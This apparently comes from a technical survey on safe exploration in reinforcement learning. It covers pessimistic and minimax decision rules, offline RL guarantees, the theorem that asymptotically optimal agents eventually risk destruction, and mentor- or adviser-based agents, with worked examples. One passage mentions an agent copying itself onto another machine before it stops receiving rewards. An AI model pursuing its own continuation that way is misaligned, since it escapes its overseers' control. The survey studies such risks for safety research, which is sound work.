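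*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) discusses the best-known objection to minimax regret, which is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between two others. Suppose option X gives 0.6 in model 1 and 0.3 in model 2, while Y gives 0.4 and 0.45. The largest regret is 0.15 for X and 0.2 for Y, so an agent that doesn't randomise picks X. Now add Z, which gives 0 in model 1 and 0.9 in model 2. The largest regrets become 0.6 for X, 0.45 for Y and 0.6 for Z, so the agent switches to Y. *Econometrics For Decision Making* argues that this is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. But the effect matters for a learning agent, because options disappear as time passes. If Z is available only at the first step, an agent that chose Y over Z will prefer X at the next step.

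### When every model offers the same optimum

The two rules are equivalent if the optimal value is the same in every model. Regret is then a constant minus the policy's value, so minimising the largest regret is the same as maximising the lowest value. In this case a pessimistic agent may choose to explore.

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and the agent doesn't know which. It can open one door per step, and it gets a reward of 1 at every step once it finds the prize and 0 before that. At $\gamma=0.9$, opening one door and then, if necessary, the other has a value of at least 0.9. Opening neither has a value of 0, so the pessimistic agent searches. Its value is at most 0.1 below that of the best policy at the start, and equal to it after the first door is opened. Choosing the first door by coin toss would raise the guaranteed expected value to 0.95.

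As well as equal optimal values, there must be a single policy that does well in every model. Heaven and hell has equal optimal values but no such policy. The table compares the three classes at $\gamma=0.9$ for agents that don't randomise, and shows the largest gap that can occur in any model.

| Class | Optimal values | Best guarantee | Gap at the start | Gap later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levers | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
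| Two doors | 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Heaven and hell | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The final zero for heaven and hell only means that nothing can improve the agent's situation after a wrong first move.

A long search can also deter a pessimist. Suppose one of $n$ doors hides the prize and the agent can get 0.5 per step by staying outside. Searching in a fixed order guarantees a value of $0.9^{n-1}$, which is 0.53 for seven doors and 0.48 for eight. The pessimist therefore searches when there are seven doors but not when there are eight, although searching in random order would be worthwhile even with sixteen.

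Adding one model to a pessimist's set can also stop it from searching, even if that model is very improbable. Suppose that staying outside in the two-door example gives 0.05 per step, and that a third model is added in which there is no prize. In that model, an agent that checks both doors gives up two rewards of 0.05, so the guarantee from searching falls from 0.9 to about 0.04. Staying outside guarantees 0.05, so the pessimist now stays outside. If staying outside gives nothing, Cohen and Hutter's agent meets its zero condition and asks its mentor.

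### When the familiar option looks worse

A pessimist also tries something new if the new option's worst case is better than what it expects from the familiar one. Sunehag and Hutter compare options whose values lie in known ranges. If one option is worth between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0.2 and 0.85, an optimist picks the second and a pessimist picks the first. A pessimist that had been relying on an option worth 0.6 would switch to the first because it is worth at least 0.7, but it could still miss up to 0.15 by not choosing the second.

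Doubts about the familiar option can have the same effect. Consider three models of levers A and B:

| Model | Prior weight | Lever A | Lever B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

With $\beta=0.5$, the agent keeps only model 1 and pulls A. If model 2 is true, A gives 0.5 as expected, and the agent never tries B. If model 3 is true, A gives nothing, which refutes models 1 and 2, and the agent switches to B.

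With $\beta=0.95$, the agent keeps all three models from the start. At $\gamma=0.9$, pulling A first guarantees only 0.36, because A might give nothing before the agent can switch. Pulling B guarantees 0.4, so the agent starts with B. If model 2 is true, it finds the reward of 0.9 that the less pessimistic agent misses.

In a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen writes that more pessimism would "almost definitely" make the agent less likely to exceed human-level performance, though he hadn't tried to prove it. In this example, however, if the mentor always pulls A and model 2 is true, the more pessimistic agent ($\beta=0.95$) usually overtakes the mentor, while the agent with $\beta=0.5$ never does. Cohen's expectation is still reasonable where people understand the familiar option well, since more pessimism then mostly makes the agent rate the alternatives lower.

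With noisy rewards, a pessimist can also get stuck on whatever it tries first. Suppose it always picks the lever with the highest *lower confidence bound*, which is the lever's average reward so far minus a margin for uncertainty. Each pull shrinks the chosen lever's margin, which tends to raise its bound. The other levers' bounds stay low because the agent collects no new data about them. The agent will switch only if its current lever's average reward falls far enough.

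### When the data come from elsewhere

The same rule works much better when somebody else has collected the data. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't experiment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists medical treatment and online education as uses, because experiments there affect real patients and students.

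Suppose a dataset covers 100 levers whose rewards are 0 or 1. Lever 1 has a true average of 0.8 and 10,000 recorded pulls. Each of the others has a true average of 0.5 and one recorded pull. An agent that trusts the recorded averages almost certainly finds some lever with an average of 1, picks it and earns 0.5 per pull on average. To be 99 per cent confident about all the levers at once, a pessimistic agent subtracts about 0.02 from the recorded average of lever 1 and more than 2 from each of the others, so it picks lever 1, which is the best lever.

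*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) explains this by the different effects of overestimates and underestimates. An agent can underestimate most policies without harm as long as it values one good policy correctly, but overestimating a single bad policy may be enough to make the agent choose it. An agent that trusts its estimates therefore needs accurate information about every policy, while a fully pessimistic one needs it only about one good policy. The paper argues that this matters in practice because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and most datasets contain little information about most policies.

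A short proof by Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, makes the point precise. Their agent keeps the models that fit the data well and applies maximin to them. Let $\hat V^\pi$ be the lowest value of $\pi$ in these models, $\hat\pi$ the policy the agent picks, and $\pi^*$ any policy we want to compare it with. If the true environment is among the models, then

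$$V_\mu^{\pi^*}-V_\mu^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;V_\mu^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;V_\mu^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}.$$

The agent's true value is at least its pessimistic value, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic value. So the agent loses at most the amount by which its models underestimate $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and all the models assign it the same value, the agent is optimal, no matter how wrong the models are about everything else.

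For MDPs, Uehara and Sun turn this into a rate. With $n$ recorded transitions and a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ that contains the truth, the loss in total discounted reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(c'|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The factor $C$ measures how poorly the data cover $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ takes no action in any state more than ten times as often as the data do, $C$ is at most 10. A hundred times as much data makes the bound ten times smaller. If the data never show what $\pi^*$ would do, $C$ can be infinite, and the bound says nothing. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes inherited coverage as the binding constraint in this setting. An exploring agent can build up the coverage it needs, but an offline agent has to accept what is in the data.

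This assumption about the data is hard to meet. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) study designers who must fix the data-collecting policy before they know anything about the environment. Even if they choose the best such policy, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can take on the order of $A^{\min(S-1,H)}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. With ten states, four actions, episodes of at least nine steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 26 million episodes, ignoring a constant factor. An agent that can adapt its exploration to what it has seen needs far fewer.

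In this worst case, Xiao and colleagues don't expect pessimism to do much better than trusting the estimates. They add that the promising results on benchmarks almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. This is compatible with the theorems of Buckman and colleagues and of Uehara and Sun. Those theorems show that a pessimist can recognise a good policy if the data cover it, but somebody has to find that policy first.

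Recent methods also reduce the pessimism. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, consider the pure worst case too conservative. For each action, their agent averages the predictions of the several models that predict the least reward, giving more weight to the lower predictions. Averaging over more models makes the agent less pessimistic. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on standard offline benchmarks, but its theorems, like the others, depend on the data covering the environment well enough.

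### A pessimist that learns from an explorer

A pessimistic agent can also learn from data that an exploring agent keeps collecting. *Tiered Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) divides users into two groups, such as volunteers who accept the risk of a new treatment and patients who don't. An exploring algorithm chooses treatments for the volunteers, and a pessimistic algorithm uses the resulting data to choose treatments for the patients.

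When the choice is between levers, the exploring algorithm picks the lever with the highest upper confidence bound, and the pessimistic one picks the lever with the highest lower confidence bound. Suppose the levers differ in average reward by at least some fixed amount. Any good algorithm that learns only from its own pulls has regret that grows at least like $\log K$ over $K$ rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that the pessimistic group's total expected regret stays below a constant that doesn't depend on $K$. If all $A-1$ inferior levers are worse than the best one by the same amount $\Delta$, this constant is of order $A/\Delta$, apart from logarithmic factors.

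The explorer has low regret, so it must pull the best lever most of the time, and the data increasingly cover the lever that the pessimist needs to know about. Suppose two levers have averages of 0.8 and 0.7. The pessimist picks the right one once the margin for the better lever is below 0.1, unless the data are unusually misleading. With the margins Huang and colleagues use, a margin that small at round 10,000 requires about 5,000 pulls of the better lever, which the explorer will usually have made by then. The probability of misleading data shrinks fast enough that the expected number of later mistakes is finite.

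The explorer's own regret still grows like $\log K$, and the division does not help in every case. Huang and colleagues show that if the difference between good and bad actions can be arbitrarily small, the pessimistic group's worst-case regret in MDPs is of the same order as an ordinary learner's, even if the explorer gives up all its own reward to collect better data. For MDPs with a fixed minimum difference, they again obtain constant regret for the pessimistic group.

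### When the mentor is already optimal

Cohen and Hutter's agent gets the evidence it lacks from a mentor. If the agent carries out its plans, its value in the limit is at least the mentor's, so it reaches the optimum whenever the gap between the mentor's value and the optimal value goes to zero. This condition is more demanding than it sounds, because the mentor must be nearly optimal from the histories that the *agent* reaches.

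In the original two-lever example, suppose the weight on model 2 is 0.6, $\beta=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The mentor pulls B if nobody has tried it yet and otherwise keeps the better lever, and the agent knows this. At each step, the agent draws model 2 with probability 0.6. Under that model, the mentor could get 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the agent's own guarantee of 0.5. With that advantage, the agent defers one time in five, so it asks the mentor with probability 0.12 per step. After about eight steps on average, the mentor tries B, the result refutes one of the models, and the agent pulls the better lever from then on without help.

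Now suppose the mentor tries B only at step 1, and afterwards keeps pulling whichever lever has given the higher reward so far. Acting alone, this mentor is strongly asymptotically optimal. But the agent has only a 0.12 probability of asking the mentor at step 1. Otherwise the agent pulls A, and from step 2 onward the mentor would pull A too. The agent then matches its mentor perfectly and, if model 2 is true, stays 0.4 below the optimum forever.

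A self-optimising mentor would avoid this problem, since its guarantee covers histories that others produced. But Cohen and Hutter's theorem assumes geometric discounting, under which even the two-lever class has no self-optimising policy. The mentor therefore has to either know the true environment already or still be willing to make the missing test when the agent asks, like the mentor who tries B whenever nobody has.

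## Does minimising over models prevent fatal exploration?

A mentor or an explorer may not survive making the missing test. An asymptotically optimal agent can't avoid this risk, because to be asymptotically optimal it must keep testing everything within its reach. A pessimistic agent generally isn't asymptotically optimal, so it need not take every such risk, but it avoids a danger only if at least one of the models it keeps includes that danger.

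### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1, any given event either happens to the agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, they call the agent "destroyed" in the first case and "incapacitated" in the second.

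An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to a situation from which it could cause the event. More exactly, the situation must recur infinitely often, a program must be able to recognise it, and there must be a computable plan of fixed length that causes the event from there with at least some fixed probability. If no such situation and plan exist, the event has become inaccessible.

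The theorem requires what the paper calls the No Heaven Assumption, which is that value in the true environment stays below 1 by some margin in the long run. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill nearly all of its effective horizon. Without this assumption, an agent that was sure of maximal rewards forever could stop exploring, since nothing could be better.

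Suppose a robot passes a cliff every day, and driving towards the cliff for ten steps destroys it with a probability of 1 per cent. The proof shows that the robot must make this drive again and again:

1. Suppose the robot takes the first nine steps infinitely often but completes the tenth only five times in its life.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth completed drive, and then gives a reward of 1 forever.
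3. The robot never completes a sixth drive, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second environment, the optimal value is 1 every time the robot has taken nine steps, while its own value stays below 1 by a margin. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.
4. The same argument applies to the first step of the drive, then to the second, and so on. The robot therefore completes the drive infinitely often.

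The probability of surviving 1,000 such drives is about 0.00004, and the probability of surviving infinitely many is zero.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately leave the definition of "destroyed" open. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They mention an agent that arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops receiving rewards. People may disagree about whether that agent has been destroyed, but the theorem holds under either definition.

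The term "incapacitated" is broader than it sounds. The paper argues that an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself has lost a great deal of ordinary capacity, like a patient in a hospital that doesn't allow pens. But the term also covers a robot whose engineers have fenced off a cliff that was its only danger, and a robot whose chance of an accident shrinks towards zero each time it passes the cliff.

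A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but only for dangers that are available on a fixed share of all steps. If the robot passed the cliff only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a weakly optimal agent could stay away from it forever. According to the paper, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if the No Heaven Assumption fails.

The theorem does not establish when the accident will happen. Inq, for example, completes long expeditions very rarely. By the formula given earlier, the probability that its draws select every step of a given ten-step expedition is at most about $4\times10^{-31}$. A danger one step away is much more pressing.

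The result also depends on the size of the model class. In the class with levers A and B, a single test identifies the true environment, so an agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal without testing again. The robot has to keep driving at the cliff because it can't rule out any computable environment, including one that rewards the sixth drive. A reader objected in an online discussion of the paper that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow and can do well without such exhaustive tests. A co-author replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A narrower class avoids the theorem, but someone has to know that the excluded environments are false.

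### Mentee, and the case for Bayes-optimality

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. When Mentee acts by itself, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy. It hands control to the mentor with probability

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for $m$ steps. The constant $\eta$ sets how eagerly it asks. The formula resembles Inq's, but Mentee learns about the mentor's policy as well as the environment, and it never designs an expedition of its own.

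Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, in the limit, Mentee's value is at least the mentor's and the probability that Mentee asks goes to zero. They assume a bounded horizon, priors with finite entropy, and model classes that contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information, so it can't keep asking at a fixed rate. Once it has nothing new to learn from watching the mentor, it can predict what the mentor would earn, and it would switch to the mentor's policy if its own were worse.

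The experiments with Mentee used ten-by-ten grids in which each cell had a probability of 0.2 of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after an agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into traps. They also had no mentor, so the comparison shows the value of having one at least as much as the value of Mentee's rule for when to defer.

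The paper is clear that only Mentee's *exploration* is safe. Mentee may still destroy itself while acting on its own best guess.

This weakness matters for a dispute in the online discussion of the paper. A reader noted that the paper calls it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring, and asked why it didn't simply conclude that Bayes-optimality should replace asymptotic optimality. The author answered that a mentor is meant to supplement Bayes-optimality, not replace it. How much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. A Bayesian agent balances learning and survival better than an agent that tries everything, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right balance.

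Another commentator defended a more modest kind of exploration. A person who tries an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether it will taste good but is confident it isn't poisonous. An agent with a good model of the world could likewise explore only where it is sure no permanent harm will follow.

The author's reply is right about priors, as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows. But the same point applies to Mentee, which relies on its prior whenever the mentor isn't in control. The commentator's proposal needs a model that already distinguishes bad meals from poisonous ones.

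### A 3 per cent chance of ruin

A small example shows how the Bayesian and pessimistic rules treat a possible trap. A safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5. In one model, with posterior weight 0.97, a risky lever gives 0.6 at every pull. In the other, with weight 0.03, the first pull of the risky lever leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever.

The Bayesian agent values the risky lever at $0.97\times0.6=0.582$, above 0.5, so it pulls it. Mentee would do the same whenever it acted by itself. A pessimist with $\beta=0.95$ also pulls the lever, because the favourable model alone has more than 95 per cent of the weight, so the agent drops the trap model. With $\beta=0.99$, the pessimist keeps both models, values the risky lever at 0 and refuses to pull it.

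A Bayesian agent can also refuse the risky lever if its model of the trap predicts a reward of $-L$ instead of 0. The lever is then worth $0.582-0.03L$, which drops below 0.5 once $L$ exceeds about 2.7. The table shows how much weight each agent must give the trap model before it refuses.

| Agent | Weight of the trap model at which it refuses |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, reward of 0 in the trap | Above 0.167 |
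| Pessimist, $\beta=0.95$ | 0.05 or more |
| Pessimist, $\beta=0.99$ | 0.01 or more |
| Bayesian, reward of −10 in the trap | Above about 0.009 |
| Bayesian, reward of −1,000 in the trap | Above about 0.0001 |

Minimising over models therefore protects the agent only against the models it retains. It can also make the agent more reckless than a Bayesian. Suppose the risky lever gives only 0.501 in the favourable model, and the trap model still has a weight of 0.03. The Bayesian values that lever at 0.486 and doesn't pull it. The pessimist with $\beta=0.95$ has dropped the trap model, so it pulls the lever and accepts a 3 per cent chance of ruin for a gain of 0.001.

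The set of retained models also depends on how the agent divides its belief among models. Suppose there are 50 risky levers instead of one, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of being a trap. The model in which all 50 are harmless has a weight of 0.22. The models with exactly one trap have weights of about 0.007 each and 0.34 in total. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimist has to keep all the one-trap models to cover enough of its belief. Every risky lever is then a trap in some retained model, so the agent refuses them all. The danger of each lever is unchanged, and a Bayesian with a reward of 0 in the trap would still pull one.

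Cohen and Hutter's agent may refuse to pull the lever and still be ruined by it. If the agent with $\beta=0.99$ knows that its mentor would pull the single risky lever, it soon hands over control, as in the earlier example with nine ruinous models. The mentor then pulls the lever, which ruins the agent if it is a trap. The theorem about unprecedented events doesn't rule this out, because it limits only what the agent does by itself.

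That theorem and the safety theorem for the Golden Handcuffs agent require a $\beta$ or an $L$ large enough for improbable threats to affect the agent's choices. Neither theorem helps if no model in the class contains the danger.

### When every action could be fatal

Keeping more models has a drawback. Suppose there are three levers and no safe alternative. Exactly one lever is fatal, and the other two give 0.6. Lever 1 is the fatal one with probability 0.01, lever 2 with probability 0.09 and lever 3 with probability 0.9.

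A pessimist that keeps all three models rates every lever at 0, so it can't use maximin to choose between them. The Bayesian picks lever 1, which is 99 per cent likely to be harmless. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimist picks lever 1 too, because it drops the improbable model in which that lever is fatal. With $\beta=0.995$, it keeps all three models and has to ask its mentor. Heaven and hell has the same difficulty, but there the agent may have no reason to think either action safer.

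Sunehag and Hutter suggest combining pessimism with optimism. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment in its class, then chooses optimistically among the remaining actions.

We can see what this achieves by adding lever B from the two-lever class, which gives either 0.4 or 0.9, to the safe lever and the single risky lever. The table compares three agents that keep all the models, and it leaves out any reward lost on the first pull of B.

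| Agent | Reward per step if B gives 0.9 | Reward per step if B gives 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.6, or 0 if the risky lever is a trap |
| Two-stage rule | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The two-stage agent tests B because the worst outcome is a small loss, but it never pulls the risky lever. If B is poor and the risky lever is harmless, the agent gives up 0.1 per step.

Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that the pessimistic stage may rule out the best action. Their guarantees for optimism then apply only to the remaining actions, which may be much worse. In the heaven and hell example, the pessimistic stage rules out both actions, and the agent has to reconsider them.

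The same thing happens in the class of all computable environments, because for any action there is a program that leads to hell if the agent takes it. The pessimistic stage then excludes every action. The rule is useful only for a class in which some actions are known to be harmless. Designers also have to decide how low a value counts as a disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen similarly argue that recent methods for seeking opportunities while avoiding dangers need further assumptions, because an agent in an unknown environment can't otherwise tell the two apart.

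### Learning with only the option to abstain

One such assumption is that similar situations have similar outcomes. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) makes this assumption for an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. At each step, the agent sees a list of $n$ numbers as input. It can abstain and receive 0, or commit to a policy it already has. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative.

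The reward for committing is positive at one familiar input, the origin, and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. (This $L$ is unrelated to the penalty $-L$.) If $L=1$, committing at an input half a unit from the origin loses at most 0.5, while committing at a distance of 100 may lose almost 100. The agent can therefore work out in advance which experiments risk only a tolerable loss.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only inside a trusted region around the origin, and it stops committing wherever in that region the results already show harm. The region is larger if the agent has more steps ahead of it. If the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The regret bound gets exponentially worse as the input dimension $n$ increases, so it is informative mainly when $n$ is small.

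They also prove that an agent has to take distance into account, because one that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret if the average distance of the inputs is infinite. Caution is not enough if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent has 100 steps, every input is 100 units away and $L=1$. Committing gives either 1 every time or −99 every time, with equal probability. An agent that commits even once has an expected loss of at least 49.5 from the bad case, and one that never commits has an expected loss of 50 from the good case. As the number of steps and the distance grow together, every algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

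The abstain option itself is a strong assumption. A parked car can safely do nothing, but a plane in flight cannot.

### An adviser who never enters traps

If abstaining isn't safe, an agent needs someone who knows what to do. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proved the first regret bound for an agent that can hand single actions to an adviser in an environment with traps. Regret is measured against the optimal policy from the start, so the loss from falling into a trap counts in full.

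The environment is one of $N$ known MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The adviser has to meet two conditions, which Kosoy calls being *$\varepsilon$-sane*:

- In every state, the adviser takes only actions that preserve the best achievable long-run value.
- In every state, the adviser takes some optimal action with a probability above $\varepsilon$.

An adviser can meet these conditions and still perform badly. If every lever in a problem is safe, an adviser who pulls levers at random is $\varepsilon$-sane for a small enough $\varepsilon$. An agent that always delegated to this adviser would never approach the optimum, so the agent has to learn to do better than its adviser.

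Each hypothesis describes the environment and how the adviser would behave in it. The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, the agent checks whether there is a hypothesis it still considers plausible under which the adviser would never take that action. If there is, the action might lead to a trap if that hypothesis is true, so the agent delegates to the adviser instead. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

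Kosoy's example of a trap is a version of heaven and hell in which the agent can still fall into hell at any later step. Under each hypothesis, there is one action the adviser would never take. The agent therefore delegates the first step. If the adviser picks action $a$, the agent can rule out the hypothesis under which $a$ is the trap and act by itself from then on.

With regret measured on a scale from 0 to 1, Kosoy's regret bound shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, while the limit on the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.9999 to 0.99999999, the agent looks 10,000 times as far ahead, but the limit on delegations rises only tenfold and the regret bound falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

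With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a value of 9 for the measure of how harmful recoverable mistakes are, the remaining factors multiply the bound by about 129, apart from an unknown constant. If that constant were 1, $1-\gamma$ would have to be as small as about $4\times10^{-13}$ for the bound to fall below 0.1. The agent must also know $\gamma$ in advance, because its settings depend on it.

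Kosoy also constructed a counterexample showing that a sane adviser isn't enough in arbitrary environments. The agent has three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and gets no reward until it first takes $c$. If it does so after 1,000 steps, rewards arrive over roughly the next 1,000 steps and then stop for good. The share of those steps that bring a reward equals the share of earlier steps on which the agent took $a$ in one environment, or $b$ in the other.

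The adviser knows when to take $c$ but flips a coin between $a$ and $b$. Each wrong choice loses only about one unit of reward, so the adviser still counts as sane. Until someone takes $c$, the environment and the adviser behave identically in both cases, and afterwards the agent learns too late to use the information. An agent that splits its choices evenly gets about 500 units of reward, while an informed agent gets 1,000. In a finite MDP, the current state would limit how much such a long record of choices could matter. Kosoy considers a stricter condition, under which advisers would also avoid small losses that arrive much later, but she suspects it may be too strong.

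### What asking for help costs

In the real world, an agent may never see the same state twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore replaces a list of possible environments with an assumption about similar inputs, called *local generalisation*. If the mentor's action is safe for one input, it must be nearly as safe for nearby inputs, with the potential loss growing by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

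The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the *product* of the payoffs. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows.

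They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the number of requests grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's regret can approach 1, even with a mentor who is always safe. They divide the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L=1$ and the agent asks in very few of them. No wrong guess has more than a 0.005 per cent chance of being fatal. But if the agent guesses wrong in half the sections, its chance of surviving a million steps is about four in a million.

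The agent fails on the sections because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result limits this complexity by requiring that the agent know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that the class be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in one place. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action. It occasionally asks for help at random, and it also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the predicted action. Learning keeps wrong predictions rare, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do.

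Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also collect high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* presents an agent that does. The paper defines regret by comparing separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$. Under asymptotic optimality, the agent in hell would count as a success, and the paper describes that criterion as unsuitable for high-stakes uses.

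The proof derives a guarantee about reward from a guarantee against catastrophe. An agent that behaves almost as safely as its mentor also visits each state with almost the same probability as the mentor. Any divergence reduces reward by at most one unit per step, so regret is at most about $T$ times the agent's total excess risk. This excess risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

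| Dimensions of the input or state | Excess chance of catastrophe, 2024 algorithm | Requests for help, 2024 algorithm | Regret and requests for help in MDPs, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| 10 | $T^{-1/21}$ | $T^{41/42}$ | $T^{21/22}$ |

For a million steps in an MDP, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000 and $T^{21/22}$ is about 534,000. In ten dimensions, the agent may need help on more than half of its steps, and a camera image has far more than ten dimensions. The rates are this slow because the mentor's demonstrations have to cover the whole space of states. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce this burden. Their agent also has to observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

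The guarantee for these agents only compares them with their mentor, so an agent with a poor mentor can also perform poorly and still satisfy it. Kosoy's agent approaches the optimum even with a mediocre adviser, but only if the environment is an MDP from a short list and the adviser sometimes takes the best action.

### Knowing a safe action and recognising danger

A mountain guide can follow one safe route without knowing which other slopes are unstable. But if the climber chooses the route and the guide has to shout "stop" in time, the guide must know every unstable slope. Most of the guarantees above need only a guide who knows one safe route.

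In human-intervention reinforcement learning, as Ebtekar and Cohen describe it, a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions until an AI overseer, trained on those interventions, can take over. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this approach better than Mentee if the overseer can recognise risky actions as they arise, because it interferes so little with an otherwise successful agent. But they doubt that people can do this in complex environments. A person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too long and complicated to carry out, and may still fail to see the danger when an agent begins it.

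If the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger, the agent needs some other way to know when to hand over control.

| Approach | What the mentor must do | When the agent hands over control |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Explore safely | When it expects to learn from the mentor |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimist | Act safely when asked | When no plan has a positive worst case, or the mentor looks much better |
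| Golden Handcuffs agent | Act safely, even after other policies have acted | When the mixture value is −1 or lower, and at random |
| Kosoy's agent | Avoid traps and sometimes take the best action | When the adviser might never take the action the agent wants |
| Plaut and colleagues' agents | Act safely, following a policy from a known class | When the situation is far from earlier examples, and at random |
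| Human-intervention learning | Recognise catastrophic actions in time | Never, because the overseer steps in |

Mentee's trigger for asking for help doesn't depend on danger, so only its exploration is safe. Other agents that ask for help detect danger through their models, priors or a measure of distance, so they can miss dangers that these don't capture.

Even a mentor who only has to act safely may face situations they would never have got into themselves. A careful driver who has never skidded may not know how to steer out of a skid. Plaut and colleagues' agents only have to be about as safe as the mentor would be in the same situation, so the benchmark includes any such gap in the mentor's skill. Kosoy's condition is stricter, because her adviser must choose safely in every state, including those that only the agent would reach.
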